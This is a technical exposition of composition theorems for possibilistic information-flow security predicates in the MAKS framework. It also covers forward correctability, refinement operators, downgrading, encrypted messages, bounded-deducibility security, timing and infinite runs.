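FCIA stops the regress. Recall that its parameter Γ consists of three sets: ∇ contains the visible events it covers, Υ the confidential events it may insert before them, and Δ the don't-care events it may add in between. The fourth alternative requires parameters Γ1 and Γ2, whose sets contain only events of the respective component, with these properties:

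- Every shared visible event is covered by at least one component: V1 ∩ V2 ⊆ ∇1 ∪ ∇2.
- Each component can insert the other's shared corrections: C1 ∩ N2 ⊆ Υ1 and C2 ∩ N1 ⊆ Υ2.
- The corrections that each component makes between the insertion and the visible event are private: N1 ∩ Δ1 ∩ E2 = ∅ and N2 ∩ Δ2 ∩ E1 = ∅.

The proof again takes the events of λ one at a time. Suppose the next event v is shared and belongs to ∇1.

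1. Split t1 into r1.v.s1, as before.
2. Use BSIA to insert the shared events of r1 at the start of t2. This may change the don't-care events in the rest of t2, including shared ones. Let r2 be the part of the corrected sequence between the inserted events and v.
3. Use FCIA to insert the shared events of r2 into the trace of component 1, directly before v. Any correction that FCIA makes before v is private, so component 2 does not notice it. All other corrections come after v.
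4. The two sides now agree up to and including v. Move this part to τ and continue with what remains.

The corrections after v may still disagree, but the same procedure deals with them at the next visible event. Since λ gets shorter each time, the construction ends. If v belongs to ∇2 instead, the components swap roles.

If only component 1 takes part in v, FCIA isn't needed. BSIA inserts the shared events of r1 into t2, and component 2 can make its own corrections after v, so ∇1 and ∇2 need to cover only the shared visible events.

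In the example with a and b, component 1 violates the FCIA requirement because it can't do v directly after a b. It first has to send an a, which isn't allowed as a correction at that point because it is a shared event. Component 2 fails in the same way. Only one of them needs to change. If component 2 no longer has to respond to an a before v, then v can belong to ∇2, and ∇1 can be empty. The fourth alternative then holds, and ⟨h, a, v⟩ is possible.

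### From the lemma to the predicates

The result for R follows from the lemma. Suppose both components satisfy R, and let σ be any possible trace of the whole system.

1. By the definition of composition, σ|E1 is a possible trace of component 1, and σ|E2 is a possible trace of component 2.
2. R for component 1 provides a possible trace t1 with t1|C1 = ⟨⟩ and t1|V1 = σ|V1. R for component 2 provides a t2 in the same way.
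3. Apply the lemma with τ = ⟨⟩ and λ = σ|V. By proper separation, t1 and t2 each show the right part of λ.
4. The lemma gives a possible trace t of the whole system with t|V = σ|V and t|C = ⟨⟩, which is what R requires.

The components in the opening example both satisfy R, but the argument fails at the third step because their composition is not well-behaved, so the lemma does not apply. R can therefore depend on an insertion predicate when components are connected, although a single component can satisfy R without satisfying any insertion predicate.

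For BSD, let β.c.α be a possible trace whose last confidential event is c. The part before c must stay the same, so τ = β and λ = α|V. In each component, BSD deletes every event after β that the component treats as confidential, including c if the component takes part in it. The lemma then zips the remaining sequences into an α′ that can follow β.

### Eleven preservation theorems

Grewe and colleagues list 11 theorems of this kind. Each assumes proper separation and well-behaved composition. If both components satisfy the predicate in the first column and meet the other requirements in its row, the whole system satisfies that predicate. The first six theorems are already in Mantel's 2002 paper.

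| Predicate | Also required of both components | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| R | – | – |
| BSD | – | – |
| BSI | BSD | – |
| BSIA | BSD | on ρ |
| FCD | BSD | on Γ |
| FCI | BSD, BSIA, totality | on Γ |
| FCIA | BSD, BSIA, totality | on ρ and Γ |
| SR | – | on N |
| SD | – | on N |
| SI | SD | on N |
| SIA | SD | on ρ and N |

#### Why insertion needs deletion

BSI needs BSD because more events may be confidential for a component than for the whole system. The earlier system, in which v can occur only in runs that begin with c2, satisfies BSI when c1 and c2 are both confidential, but not when c2 becomes a don't-care event.

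Connecting components can cause the same change. Let this system be component 1, and let c2 be a message that component 2 can send at any time. In component 1, c2 has to be confidential, but in the whole system only c1 is confidential, so BSI fails for the whole system. The theorem does not apply because component 1 violates BSD. Deleting c2 from ⟨c2, v⟩ leaves ⟨v⟩, which is not a possible trace.

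The additional requirement is seldom a burden. All five definitions in the MAKS library that use BSI or BSIA also include BSD.

#### Conditions on ρ

In the theorems for BSIA, SIA and FCIA, the ρ of the whole system must contain every event in the ρ of each component. An insertion that is admissible in the whole system is then also admissible in the components, so their predicates cover it. The condition always holds if ρ contains all events, but it can fail if ρ = C. In the opening example, m would then belong to the ρ of component 2 but not to the ρ of the whole system.

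#### Conditions on Γ

The whole system's guarantee can't be stronger than those of its components. The system's sets ∇ and Υ, restricted to a component's events, must therefore lie within that component's ∇ and Υ. The system's Δ must contain all the don't-care events that the components may use between a perturbation and the next visible event.

These corrections must not start another regress. For FCD, they must be private in both components, because FCD only deletes events and can't handle an event that the other component inserts. For FCI and FCIA, they need to be private in only one component, provided that its Υ contains any shared corrections that the other component makes.

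The theorem for FCI requires each component to be total in all the confidential events in its Υ, while the one for FCIA requires this only for those events that the other component may use as corrections before a visible event.

#### Conditions on N

The strict predicates allow no corrections, so the views have to agree more closely, with N ∩ E1 = N1 and N ∩ E2 = N2. Together with proper separation, this means no shared event is a don't-care event, and the first alternative of well-behaved composition holds automatically.

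Grewe and colleagues do not mention this condition in their report, but Bračevac and colleagues include it in the formal proof. The theorems would be false without it. Suppose component 1 has the possible traces ⟨h, k, l⟩, ⟨h, l⟩, ⟨l⟩ and their prefixes, and treats both h and k as confidential. It satisfies SD, because deleting the last confidential event always leaves a possible trace. Now suppose it is connected to a component with which it shares no events, and k is a don't-care event for the whole system. The last confidential event in ⟨h, k, l⟩ is then h, so SD requires ⟨k, l⟩ to be possible, which it is not. SR fails on the same trace.

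### The predicates without a theorem

D, I and IA, which allow corrections anywhere in a trace, have no preservation theorem. The zipping lemma leaves the part of the trace it has already merged unchanged, but corrections for these predicates may have to change that part.

This can make D fail when two components are connected. Suppose both components take part in a visible event v. Component 1 has a secret input h, a message m and a visible output l1. It can produce l1 only after an h or an m, and it can send an m only before the first v. Component 1 satisfies D, because the correction can replace h with an m at the start of the trace. It violates BSD, because it cannot send an m after v.

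Component 2 receives m and has its own secret event k, which it refuses once it has received an m. It never refuses an m or a v. Component 2 satisfies D because deleting an m or a k never makes a later event impossible. It also satisfies BSIA if ρ contains all events, because a k then has to be inserted only where k is possible. The composition is therefore well-behaved.

The whole system can produce ⟨v, k, h, l1⟩. D requires a possible trace without h in which v, k and l1 still occur in this order. For that, component 1 would have to send an m before v, but then component 2 would refuse k. No such trace exists, so the whole system violates D. Someone who sees l1 after v and knows that k occurred between them can conclude that h has occurred.

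The same failure occurs for IA if we change the example slightly so that l1 is possible from the start, but an h blocks it unless component 1 has already sent an m. Inserting an h into ⟨v, k, l1⟩ then requires an m before v, and component 2 again refuses the k.

A specifier who expects to connect a component to others therefore has a practical reason to choose BSD over D. A component that satisfies D but not BSD may look secure enough on its own, but satisfying D does not guarantee that the combined system will be secure.

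## What follows from the composition theorem

Researchers had been publishing composition results since 1987, many with unrelated proofs. Mantel sorts these results by whether corrections in one component can change the other component's trace.

### Three classes of results

In the simplest class, corrections never pass from one component to the other. This is clearly true if the components share no events. It is also true of any definition that uses the view (L, ∅, H), because that view has no don't-care events and so there are no corrections. Noninference, separability and the perfect security property are therefore preserved however the components are connected.

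In the next class, corrections pass between components in only one direction. The typical case is a cascade, where every shared event is an output of the first component and an input of the second. Under the view (L, H \ HI, HI), a high-level message between them is a don't-care event for the first component and a confidential event for the second. The first component can use the message in a correction, which the second must then absorb, and it can do so if it satisfies BSI.

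In the last class, corrections pass between components in both directions, which can happen when the components form a loop. Forward correctability still composes in this case because it includes FCI, which stops the corrections from triggering each other endlessly.

The table lists what happens when both components satisfy the same property. "Yes" means that the whole system then satisfies it too.

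| Property | Unconnected | Cascade | Any connection | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No corrections |
| Separability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No corrections |
| Perfect security property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No corrections |
| Nondeducibility on outputs | Yes | With a restriction | With a restriction | No corrections, but the connection can shrink ρ |
| Generalized noninference | Yes | No | No | The second component may be unable to absorb a correction |
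| Generalized noninterference | Yes | Yes | No | BSI absorbs corrections, but a loop can make them endless |
| Interleaving-based generalized noninterference | Yes | Yes | No | The same, with I in place of BSI |
| Forward correctability | Yes | Yes | Yes | FCI ends the exchange of corrections |
| Weakened forward correctability | Yes | Yes | Yes | A weaker form of FCI is enough |

McLean had classified such results by the type of connection, but one of Mantel's classes can include results for different types. For example, composition preserves generalized noninference in unconnected systems and noninference under every type of connection because, in both cases, no correction reaches the other component.

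The theorem covers nondeducibility on outputs only if the connection uses no inputs meant for low-level users. Suppose component 2 lets Alice write a secret note only after Bob has posted a public message. It satisfies the property because ρ contains user inputs, so notes may depend on them. If component 1 posts the message in Bob's place, the message is no longer a user input of the whole system and drops out of ρ. BSIA then requires ⟨note, message⟩ to be possible. It is not, so the property fails even though no secret has leaked.

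Generalized noninference can fail in a cascade, as in the example that opened the previous section, where each component satisfies it on its own. McLean's introduction lists generalized noninference as surviving a cascade with itself, but for event systems this example rules that out. In Mantel's restatement of McLean's results, it survives only if one of the two components satisfies something stronger:

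| First component | Second component | Whole cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Noninference | Generalized noninference | Generalized noninference |
| Generalized noninference | Generalized noninterference | Generalized noninference |
| Generalized noninference | Separability, and never refuses an input | Generalized noninference |
| Generalized noninterference | Separability, and never refuses an input | Generalized noninterference |

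In the top row, the first component makes no potentially problematic corrections. In the other rows, the second component can accommodate any such corrections. Separability alone would not be enough for this, because a component that refuses a message also blocks every correction that uses that message.

The interleaving-based version of generalized noninterference consists of D and I, for which the framework has no preservation theorems. The previous section showed that D alone can fail when one component sends messages to another. D and I together are preserved in a cascade, as a short direct proof shows. The two predicates allow any secret inputs to replace those in a trace, at any points between the visible events. Component 1 therefore has a trace with the required secret inputs and visible events. The secret messages to component 2 in this trace are secret inputs of component 2. Component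 2 therefore has a trace with the same visible events and exactly these messages at the same points, so the two traces fit together. In a loop, component 2's trace might add messages to component 1, and component 1's trace would then no longer match. Zakinthinos and Lee proved in 1995 that McCullough's original version is preserved by every connection without feedback, as McCullough had conjectured.

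### Weakened forward correctability

Restrictiveness was the first property known to be preserved under arbitrary connections. Forward correctability replaced it because the newer property is weaker and therefore easier to prove. Mantel weakened forward correctability further by checking which parts of it the zipping lemma needs.

Forward correctability consists of BSD, BSI, FCD and FCI under the view (L, H \ HI, HI), where ∇ and Υ contain all inputs and Δ is empty. The lemma requires BSI and FCI to insert events into the components' traces, and BSD to remove the secrets before the two traces are joined. The construction does not use FCD, so Mantel drops it.

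He also relaxes FCI. With an empty Δ, a component may not make any correction between the inserted secret event and the visible event after it. The lemma only requires that such corrections do not involve the other component. Internal events always meet this requirement, because components share only inputs and outputs. Weakened forward correctability is therefore the combination of

BSD, BSI, and FCI with ∇ = I, Δ = E \ (I ∪ O) and Υ = I.

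These parameters satisfy the conditions for corrections in both directions:

- Every shared visible event is an input of one of the two components, so that component's ∇ contains it.
- Every correction that reaches a component from outside is one of its high-level inputs, so its Υ contains it.
- Every event in Δ is internal and hence private.

The whole system satisfies the weakened property with its own I and O, so it can be connected to further components in the same way.

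Weakened forward correctability permits some systems that forward correctability rules out. For example, a server may accept secret commands at any time but have to process each one in an internal step before it accepts another public request. If a command is inserted directly before a request, the server can't produce the resulting sequence, so forward correctability fails. The weakened property holds because the correction may add the internal step between the command and the request.

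The other system is Mantel's own. It has a high-level input hi, a high-level output ho and a low-level input li. It can accept hi at any time. It can produce ho only as the first event of a run, and it accepts li at most once, and never as the first event. If we write hi* for any number of hi's, including none, its possible traces have the following forms:

- hi*
- hi.hi*.li.hi*
- ho.hi*
- ho.hi*.li.hi*

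Deleting hi from ⟨hi, li⟩ leaves ⟨li⟩, which is not a possible trace. BSD allows the correction ⟨ho, li⟩, but FCD permits no correction before li, so the system violates forward correctability. The system satisfies the weakened property, since inserting another hi before li always works and BSI can replace an initial ho with a hi. An observer who sees li knows that either hi or ho came first but not which one, and only hi is secret, so rejecting this system would not protect any secret.

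The example also works if the system accepts every low-level input. Suppose that hi, ho and li are always possible, and that a low-level output lo can occur only after an li that follows some hi or ho. Deleting hi from ⟨hi, li, lo⟩ again requires adding a ho before li, so FCD fails while the weakened property holds.

This contradicts the claim by Zakinthinos and Lee (1996), in *How and why feedback composition fails*, that forward correctability is the weakest composable property of those that only rule out conditions on low-level inputs. Weakened forward correctability is also of this type, since the only visible events in its ∇ are low-level inputs. Mantel traces the disagreement to a theorem in their paper that relies on undefined notions, such as a condition that a high-level event "makes true". His counterexample disproves their claim for event systems, although he does not claim that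 his own property is the weakest.

Mantel concludes that the new property makes forward correctability obsolete. This seems reasonable if the goal is to protect high-level inputs in a system of connected components. Unwinding proofs also become shorter because they no longer need fcrf, the condition for FCD. The Isabelle library of Bračevac and colleagues contains forward correctability but not the new, weaker property. Its users can assemble the new property from predicates that already have unwinding and preservation theorems.

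### Components that need no proof

As the section on the predicates noted, many of them hold automatically for a component that has no confidential events or no visible ones. Bračevac and colleagues give the conditions:

| Predicates | No confidential events | No visible events |
|---|---|---|
| R, D, BSD, FCD, FCI, FCIA | Always hold | Always hold |
| IA, BSIA | Always hold | Hold if ρ contains all of C and N |
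| I, BSI | Always hold | Hold if the component is total in C |
| SR, SD, SI, SIA | Always hold | Can fail |

The strict predicates can fail because they treat don't-care events like visible ones. For example, if a component can write a log entry only after a secret command, SR fails even though the observer sees neither event.

A component with only high-level events satisfies separability, and therefore also nondeducibility on outputs, the perfect security property, noninference and generalized noninference. If the component also never refuses an input, it satisfies generalized noninterference and forward correctability.

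Mantel concludes from this that engineers should design a system so that as few components as possible handle both secret and visible events. Only these components need a security proof, and the preservation theorems then cover the whole system. The others can be completely untrusted. Even a Trojan horse, a program that secretly works for an outsider, may connect to the secret side of a proven component, provided the Trojan horse has no visible events.

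Suppose a payroll system sends salaries to a report generator from an unknown vendor, and the generator's only external output goes to the personnel office. If the payroll system satisfies separability, the combined system does too, whatever the generator does with the salaries. The generator may even send instructions back to the payroll system, because these are high-level inputs and separability prevents them from affecting what low-level users see.

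The rule needs more care if the critical component satisfies only generalized noninterference. The component may use messages to the untrusted program in its corrections, and a program that does not accept such a message can cause a leak even if it has no visible events. An engineer can prevent this with a small buffer that accepts every message and discards those that the program cannot accept at that moment. Direct feedback from the program is also a problem, because feedback loops can break generalized noninterference.

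*Nondeducibility on strategies*, an older definition that Wittbold and Johnson proposed in 1990, addresses the same threat. It requires that a low-level user cannot tell which strategy a high-level user is following, so a Trojan horse cannot signal through its choice of actions. Mantel reports that this definition is equivalent to noninference in trace-based models.

### Predicates that emerge from the connection

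A system can also satisfy a predicate that nobody has proved for its components in any meaningful form. Suppose components 1 and 2 both satisfy BSD and BSI, and corrections cross between them in at most one direction. Let c be a secret event in which only component 1 takes part, and v a visible event in which only component 2 takes part. Then, in any trace of the whole system with no secret events after v, c can be inserted directly before v with no correction between them, because component 1 does not take part in v and can make all its corrections after v.

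This is FCI with ∇ = {v}, Υ = {c} and an empty Δ. Component 1 satisfies it trivially because v is not one of its events, and component 2 does because c is not one of its events. By the preservation theorem, the whole system also satisfies FCI. The predicate is not trivial for the whole system because both events belong to it, and knowing only the system's events is not enough to tell that the predicate holds.

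A loop requires FCI, so this effect can make feedback safe. In the loop from the previous section, the visible event v could never occur after an h, because component 2 first had to follow every a with a b, and component 1 had to follow every b with another a.

With a relay added, component 2 sends each b to the relay, which passes it on to component 1 as a message d. Component 1 reacts to d as it used to react to b. After an h, component 1 sends an a and component 2 sends a b. The relay does not take part in v, so it can delay d until v has occurred. The trace ⟨h, a, b, v⟩ is therefore possible, and an observer who sees v can no longer conclude that h has not occurred.

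The same argument works for longer loops. No event belongs to more than two components, so a loop of three or more always contains a component that does not take part in v and can wait. Mantel's general theorem covers any number of components under four conditions:

1. Every shared event is an output of one component and an input of another.
2. Each component's view has the same visible events as the system's view, restricted to that component, and treats all of the system's secrets as confidential.
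3. Each component satisfies BSD and BSI.
4. Between any two components, corrections cross in at most one direction. That is, N1 ∩ E2 or N2 ∩ E1 is empty.

The whole system then satisfies BSD and BSI, along with several nontrivial instances of FCI. Checking the components in pairs would not show this. Once components 1 and 2 are connected, the pair both sends corrections to the relay and receives them from it. The only conditions that can then apply are those for corrections in both directions, which require FCI. The theorem derives FCI from the earlier connection, so the verifier never has to prove it.

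For generalized noninterference, the fourth condition means that no two components send high-level messages directly to each other. They may still exchange low-level messages in both directions.

Zakinthinos and Lee had reached a similar result by a different route. In 1995, they showed that a loop becomes safe if a special component delays all high-level feedback until after the next low-level event. In 1996, they showed that this component is unnecessary if every feedback path contains at least three components. They proved that only direct feedback between two components can break generalized noninterference in a system whose components all satisfy it. Mantel calls this result astonishing and obtains it as a special case of his theorem.

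The result is less surprising given what the relay does. The relay only needs to be able to delay its message. If it almost always forwards messages at once, v will rarely occur soon after an h, but the theorem concerns only what is possible.

### Dividing a requirement among software agents

The preservation theorems let a designer derive a system's security from the security of its components, but designers usually start with a requirement on the whole system and have to work out what each component must satisfy. *Towards Using Possibilistic Information Flow Control to Design Secure Multiagent Systems* does this for systems of software agents, which are programs that act independently for different parties. For one class of confidentiality requirements, it proves a theorem that directly states what each agent must satisfy. The theorem applies regardless of how the agents work internally,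 and similar derivations are possible for other requirements or slightly different platforms.

One application is comparison shopping, in which an agent collects offers from several shops for a customer. Schaefer examined its security problems in *Secure Mobile Multiagent Systems In Virtual Marketplaces*, and Hutter, Mantel, Schaefer and Schairer used it as a case study in 2007. A much simplified marketplace, not taken from either work, is enough to show how to divide a requirement.

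A customer's agent asks shops A and B for prices and may then buy from A. Each shop has an agent of its own. The requirement is that shop A must not be able to deduce that shop B has made an offer, so the whole system should satisfy BSD from shop A's standpoint. The visible events are ask-A, quote-A and buy-A. The event quote-B is confidential, and ask-B is a don't-care event. The three agents then have very different obligations:

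- **Shop A's agent** takes part only in visible events, so it needs no proof.
- **Shop B's agent** takes part only in ask-B and quote-B, and its view treats both as confidential. It has no visible events, so BSD holds automatically, as does BSIA if ρ contains both events. But it must never refuse a request, because the customer's agent may use ask-B in a correction.
- **The customer's agent** takes part in all five events and needs a real proof of BSD. The proof fails if the agent contacts A only after hearing from B, because ask-A then reveals that B has made an offer. It succeeds if the agent contacts the shops independently and may buy from A without waiting for B.

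The designer could also treat ask-B as confidential for the customer's agent. No correction would then reach shop B's agent, so that agent could refuse requests. But the customer's agent would also have to hide whether it had contacted B at all.

If shop A must also be unable to deduce that B has *not* made a particular offer, the system needs an insertion predicate as well. The customer's agent can't satisfy one if it always chooses the cheaper shop. Inserting a lower offer from B before buy-A produces an impossible trace, so shop A can deduce from a sale that B had not undercut it. Dividing the requirement differently would not help, because the agent is meant to let B's offer influence whether it buys from A. The designer has to either permit this inference or change what the agent does.

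## What the predicates leave out

In the marketplace example, BSD guarantees that whatever shop A observes could also have happened without an offer from shop B, though this may be very unlikely. If the customer's agent hardly ever buys from A without an offer from B, a sale is strong evidence that B made an offer, although A can never be certain.

### Probability

A hypothetical machine has two confidential inputs, in0 and in1, and two visible outputs, out0 and out1. All four events can happen at any time, so every sequence of them is a possible trace and all 14 predicates hold. However, each output repeats the latest input with 99% probability and shows the opposite bit otherwise. Before the first input, the machine tosses a fair coin.

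Suppose an input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. Once he sees the output, one value has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. His remaining uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy, is

−0.99 · log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 · log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The output therefore reveals about 0.92 bits of a one-bit secret.

A predicate can also fail because of a leak that hardly matters. Suppose another machine outputs random bits unrelated to its input, except that after in1 it has a one-in-a-million chance of showing an error message that never appears otherwise. BSD fails because the message proves that in1 occurred, yet an output reveals on average only about half a millionth of a bit of information about the input.

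MAKS ignores probabilities by design. *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs* (Mantel and Sabelfeld, 2002) describes this as a common assumption. Ignoring probabilities lets the predicates apply to early specifications, before the probabilities are known, and they can already expose some leaks there. An observation that is possible only with a secret event, or only without it, cannot be equally likely in both cases, so it is a warning whatever the probabilities are.

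Quantitative methods measure how much a system leaks, whereas a predicate only gives a yes or no. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2017) starts from the premise that systems can't in general avoid all correlation between secrets and observations, and studies how measures of leakage behave under composition. If two components report on the same secret and their errors are independent, then together they leak at most the sum of what each leaks alone, as measured by Shannon entropy. For example, two copies of the 99% machine that receive the same bit together leak about 0.98 bits, while the sum of their separate leaks is 1.84. A designer can therefore set a limit on total leakage and divide it among such components.

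To measure leakage in bits, someone has to supply a probability for every choice, including those that depend on users or on how an operating system schedules its tasks. Someone also has to decide how many bits of leakage are acceptable.

### Refinement

If an engineer eliminates the 1% error in the first machine, the machine always repeats the latest secret, and BSD and BSI both fail. The repaired machine is still a refinement of the faulty one, because the faulty one could already produce every trace that the repaired one can. This is an extreme case of the problem in the 16-trace example from the first section, where a secret event h and two visible events l1 and l2 could each occur at most once, in any order. After an engineer restricted l2 to occur only after l1 or h, someone who saw only l2 could deduce that h had occurred.

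Mantel gives two refinement operators that avoid such leaks. Each takes a system, an unwinding relation from its security proof, and a list of events that the engineer wants to disable in particular states. For the perfect security property, the unwinding relation is symmetric, and related states must allow the same visible events. Disabling a secret event never violates this condition, but disabling a visible event in one state violates it if a related state still allows the event. In that case, one operator disables the event in all related states as well, and the other leaves it enabled.

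In the example, a state records which of the three events have occurred, so there are eight states. The unwinding relation connects any two states that differ only in whether h has occurred. The engineer wants to disable l2 in the initial state. This makes the state in which only l2 has occurred unreachable, so the request also disables l1 and h in that state.

The operator that disables more also has to disable l2 in the state where only h has occurred, because that state is related to the initial one, so l2 can occur only after l1. The operator that disables less keeps l2 in the initial state, because the related state still allows it, and keeps l1 after l2 for the same reason. It carries out only the request to disable h after l2.

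| System | When l2 can occur | When h can occur | Possible traces | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | At any time | At any time | 16 | Yes |
| Engineer's version | After l1 or h | At any time | 11 | No |
| Operator that disables more | After l1 | At any time | 9 | Yes |
| Operator that disables less | At any time | Not after l2 unless l1 has also occurred | 14 | Yes |

Both operators only remove transitions, so they also preserve every safety property. An engineer can develop a system without considering security, prove the unwinding conditions at any stage, and use the operators from then on without repeating the proof.

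Mantel also proves that the operators are optimal if the unwinding relation is minimal and the request meets some assumptions. The first operator then keeps as many transitions as it can while disabling everything on the list. The second disables as much of the list as it can without disabling anything else. Both guarantees are relative to the given unwinding relation and cover only one refinement step, because the relation may no longer be minimal afterwards. For example, suppose an engineer first disables h everywhere. Disabling l2 in the initial state would then be safe, because no secrets remain. But with the old relation, the second operator still leaves l2 enabled there, because l2 is also enabled in a related state that the system can no longer reach. Mantel left open how to find minimal relations efficiently in practice.

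Don't-care events require more bookkeeping. The operator for BSD and BSIA uses a record of which transitions the security proof matched with which others. If the engineer disables a transition, the operator also disables every transition that relied on it. In the logging server from the earlier sections, the reply after a command relies on the reply without a command. If an engineer disables the reply without a command, the operator also disables the reply after a command, so the server is secure but never replies.

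When a system has several observers, closing a leak to one can open a leak to another. Mantel therefore combines the unwinding relations of all observers who can see an event before deciding where to disable it. By his account, an earlier method by Jeremy Jacob handled the observers one at a time, deleting traces from a finished design until the system was secure. The process was not guaranteed to end or to leave a useful system. Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf avoided the problem in 1994 by requiring low-level behaviour to be deterministic. Refinement can't introduce a leak into such a system, but the requirement also forbids harmless choices that an abstract specification would normally leave open.

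Another form of refinement replaces an abstract action with the steps that implement it. Hutter (2006) studied this form within MAKS in *Possibilistic Information Flow Control in MAKS and Action Refinement*. Adding probabilities does not remove the difficulties either. Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann (2002), in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional - Sometimes*, studied a notion of refinement that preserves confidentiality in a probabilistic setting. They found that refining one subsystem this way does not always preserve the confidentiality of the larger system, and gave a condition under which it does.

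### Intended release

The basic predicates forbid any flow from C to V, but many systems have to release some information about their secrets. For example, a login page that rejects a guess reveals that the password is something else. The page violates the predicates if the specifier makes the password confidential, but making it a don't-care event instead means the predicates no longer protect it.

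Bossi, Piazza and Rossi, in *Modelling Downgrading in Information Flow Security*, give the example of a device that passes data from the low level to the high level. In theory nothing has to flow back, but in practice the high level must be able to slow the low level down, or its buffers will overflow.

#### Release through a trusted channel

One solution is an *intransitive* policy, which lets information flow from the high level to a trusted *downgrader*, and from the downgrader to the low level, but not directly from high to low. Suppose a press officer decides which secret drafts to publish. The system can produce ⟨draft, release, publish⟩ but can't publish without a draft, so BSD fails. An intransitive policy allows this flow because it passes through the press officer. A system that published drafts without a release would still be insecure.

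John Rushby formalised this idea for deterministic systems. Goguen and Meseguer's purge deletes every secret command, but his keeps those whose effects may have reached the observer through the downgrader. Mantel extended the basic security predicates to intransitive policies in 2001. According to Bossi and colleagues, earlier approaches were mostly limited to deterministic systems and so did not apply to distributed ones.

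Bossi and colleagues use process algebra and require every reachable state of a system to be secure. Without this requirement, a check can miss leaks that begin after the first authorised release. For example, the press system might wait for approval of the first draft and then publish all later drafts automatically.

van der Meyden and Zhang also consider nondeterministic systems, including attacks in which several agents share what they know through channels outside the system. Two agents may each receive only permitted information and still be able to deduce a secret together.

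An intransitive policy specifies the route information may take, but not how much information may flow along it. After the press officer approves a draft, the policy alone does not ensure that the publication omits the names of confidential sources.

#### Encrypted messages

Encryption causes a similar problem, because a ciphertext depends on the secret inside it. Suppose an agent always sends one encrypted message, which contains *yes* if the agent has received a secret order and *no* otherwise. Deleting the order from the trace leaves the ciphertext of *yes* without an order. The system cannot produce that trace, so BSD fails, even though someone without the key learns nothing.

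Hutter and Schairer (2004), in *Possibilistic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Encrypted Communication*, extended MAKS to such systems. Their version distinguishes the sending of a message from its content and treats ciphertexts the observer can't tell apart as the same observation. The altered run may then contain the ciphertext of *no*, and the agent passes.

This is only justified if the encryption produces a fresh ciphertext each time, even for the same text. If the same text always produces the same ciphertext, an observer who sees two different ciphertexts in a row knows that the answer has changed, even if he can learn nothing from either one alone.

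An attacker may also interfere with messages. *Dolev-Yao Information Flow* (Lund and Mödersheim) models an attacker who controls the whole network but can decrypt only messages for which he has the key. Unlike in similar earlier work, he can also send the program arbitrary bit strings, including malformed messages.

#### Limits on what an observer may learn

*Bounded-Deducibility Security* (BD Security) lets a specifier state how much an observer may learn and when the restriction ends. Popescu, Bauereiss and Lammich (2021), in *Bounded-Deducibility Security*, define it with four ingredients:

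- O(τ) is the sequence of observations that a trace τ produces.
- S(τ) is the sequence of secrets that τ produces.
- The *bound* B is a relation between sequences of secrets. If B(s, s′) holds, an observer must not be able to rule out s′ when the actual secrets are s.
- The *trigger* T specifies transitions that end the protection.

A system is secure if, for every trace τ in which T never occurs and every s′ with B(S(τ), s′), there is a trace τ′ with O(τ′) = O(τ) and S(τ′) = s′.

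If the bound B always holds and the trigger T never occurs, BD Security is nondeducibility, which the MAKS library lacks. BD Security sets no fixed limits on where corrections may go and, unlike BSI, does not require a secret to be possible at every point between the observations. Its flexibility comes from choosing what counts as a secret and which secrets must remain plausible.

*CoSMeDis* (Bauereiß, Pesenti Gritti and colleagues, 2017) applies the definition to a social network. One of its policies covers the updates to a particular post. A group of users may learn at most that there have been none yet, unless the post becomes public or one of the users is an administrator, is the post's owner, or becomes the owner's friend. The secrets are the successive contents of the post, and B(s, s′) holds unless s is empty and s′ is not. If the owner has written "lunch at noon", the group must not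 be able to rule out "lunch at one", a series of five updates, or no update at all.

The exceptions in the policy form the trigger, which is coarse because the definition excludes every trace that contains it. If an observer becomes the owner's friend on Tuesday and the owner ends the friendship on Wednesday, this policy does not protect an update on Thursday, and protecting it requires a different policy.

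CoSMeDis consists of any number of servers, called nodes, that can share posts and let users make friends on other nodes. When one node sends a post, another performs a matching action to receive it. The attackers are groups of users at each node, who can also observe all network traffic except the confidential content of messages. Bauereiß and colleagues proved a composition theorem in Isabelle that derives a guarantee for the whole network from guarantees for its nodes. The theorem does not restrict the content of the policies, but it requires every secret to have a unique source node. Posts meet this condition because each post originates at one node and the others receive only copies, but a secret that two nodes produce together does not meet it.

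The preservation theorems for MAKS instead require components to accommodate each other's corrections. CoSMeDis shows that the BD approach works for a running application with detailed policies.

Work on programs also treats release as a point where the comparison between two runs may stop. Noninterference requires the runs to look the same to the observer for their entire length. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (2026) requires only that "if there is no relevant release, noninterference must continue", which avoids having to classify every pair of steps as a release or not. A release is relevant only if the policy allows it, and events that the observer cannot see never count as part of one.

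### Timing

A server might reply after a millisecond when there is no secret command and after a second when there is one. The visible trace is the same in both cases, so MAKS misses the leak, although anyone with a clock can detect it.

The usual remedy is to make time visible in the traces. Milushev (2013) points out in *Reasoning about Hyperproperties* that each event can carry a number for the time it occurs. Alternatively, the model can include a visible *tick* event. Suppose the server replies after three ticks if it has received a command and after one tick if it hasn't. Deleting the command from ⟨command, tick, tick, tick, reply⟩ leaves a reply after three ticks, which is impossible without a command. Corrections can't remove visible ticks, so BSD fails, as it should.

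Adding ticks makes the system larger and the proof harder. It also requires the specifier to know how long each step takes, which may depend on hardware that nobody has chosen yet. Composition is also difficult because at most two components can share an event in MAKS, so a single tick can't advance three components at once.

### Endless runs

A trace in MAKS is always finite, whereas a web server may run forever. Milushev argues that the framework is therefore unsuitable for systems with endless runs. One of his examples is a system with only two runs. The first alternates forever between a secret event h and a visible event l, and the second consists of three l events. A security condition defined only on finite runs does not cover the first run, so the system satisfies it. But an observer who sees a fourth l knows that h has occurred.

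In MAKS, however, a set of traces also contains every finite beginning of a run. The sequence ⟨h, l, h, l, h, l, h, l⟩ is therefore a trace, and no trace without h contains four l's, so R fails. Another of Milushev's examples repeats l1, h1, h2, l2 forever. The endless run has no last secret event to delete, but its beginning ⟨l1, h1, h2, l2⟩ has one, and BSD fails there. These examples are a problem for definitions based only on complete runs, but not for MAKS.

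MAKS misses leaks that depend on something never happening again, as with a warrant canary. Suppose a company promises to keep publishing notices until it receives a secret order. Every endless run without an order then contains infinitely many notices, but finite traces can't express this, because any finite series of notices may be the beginning of an endless one.

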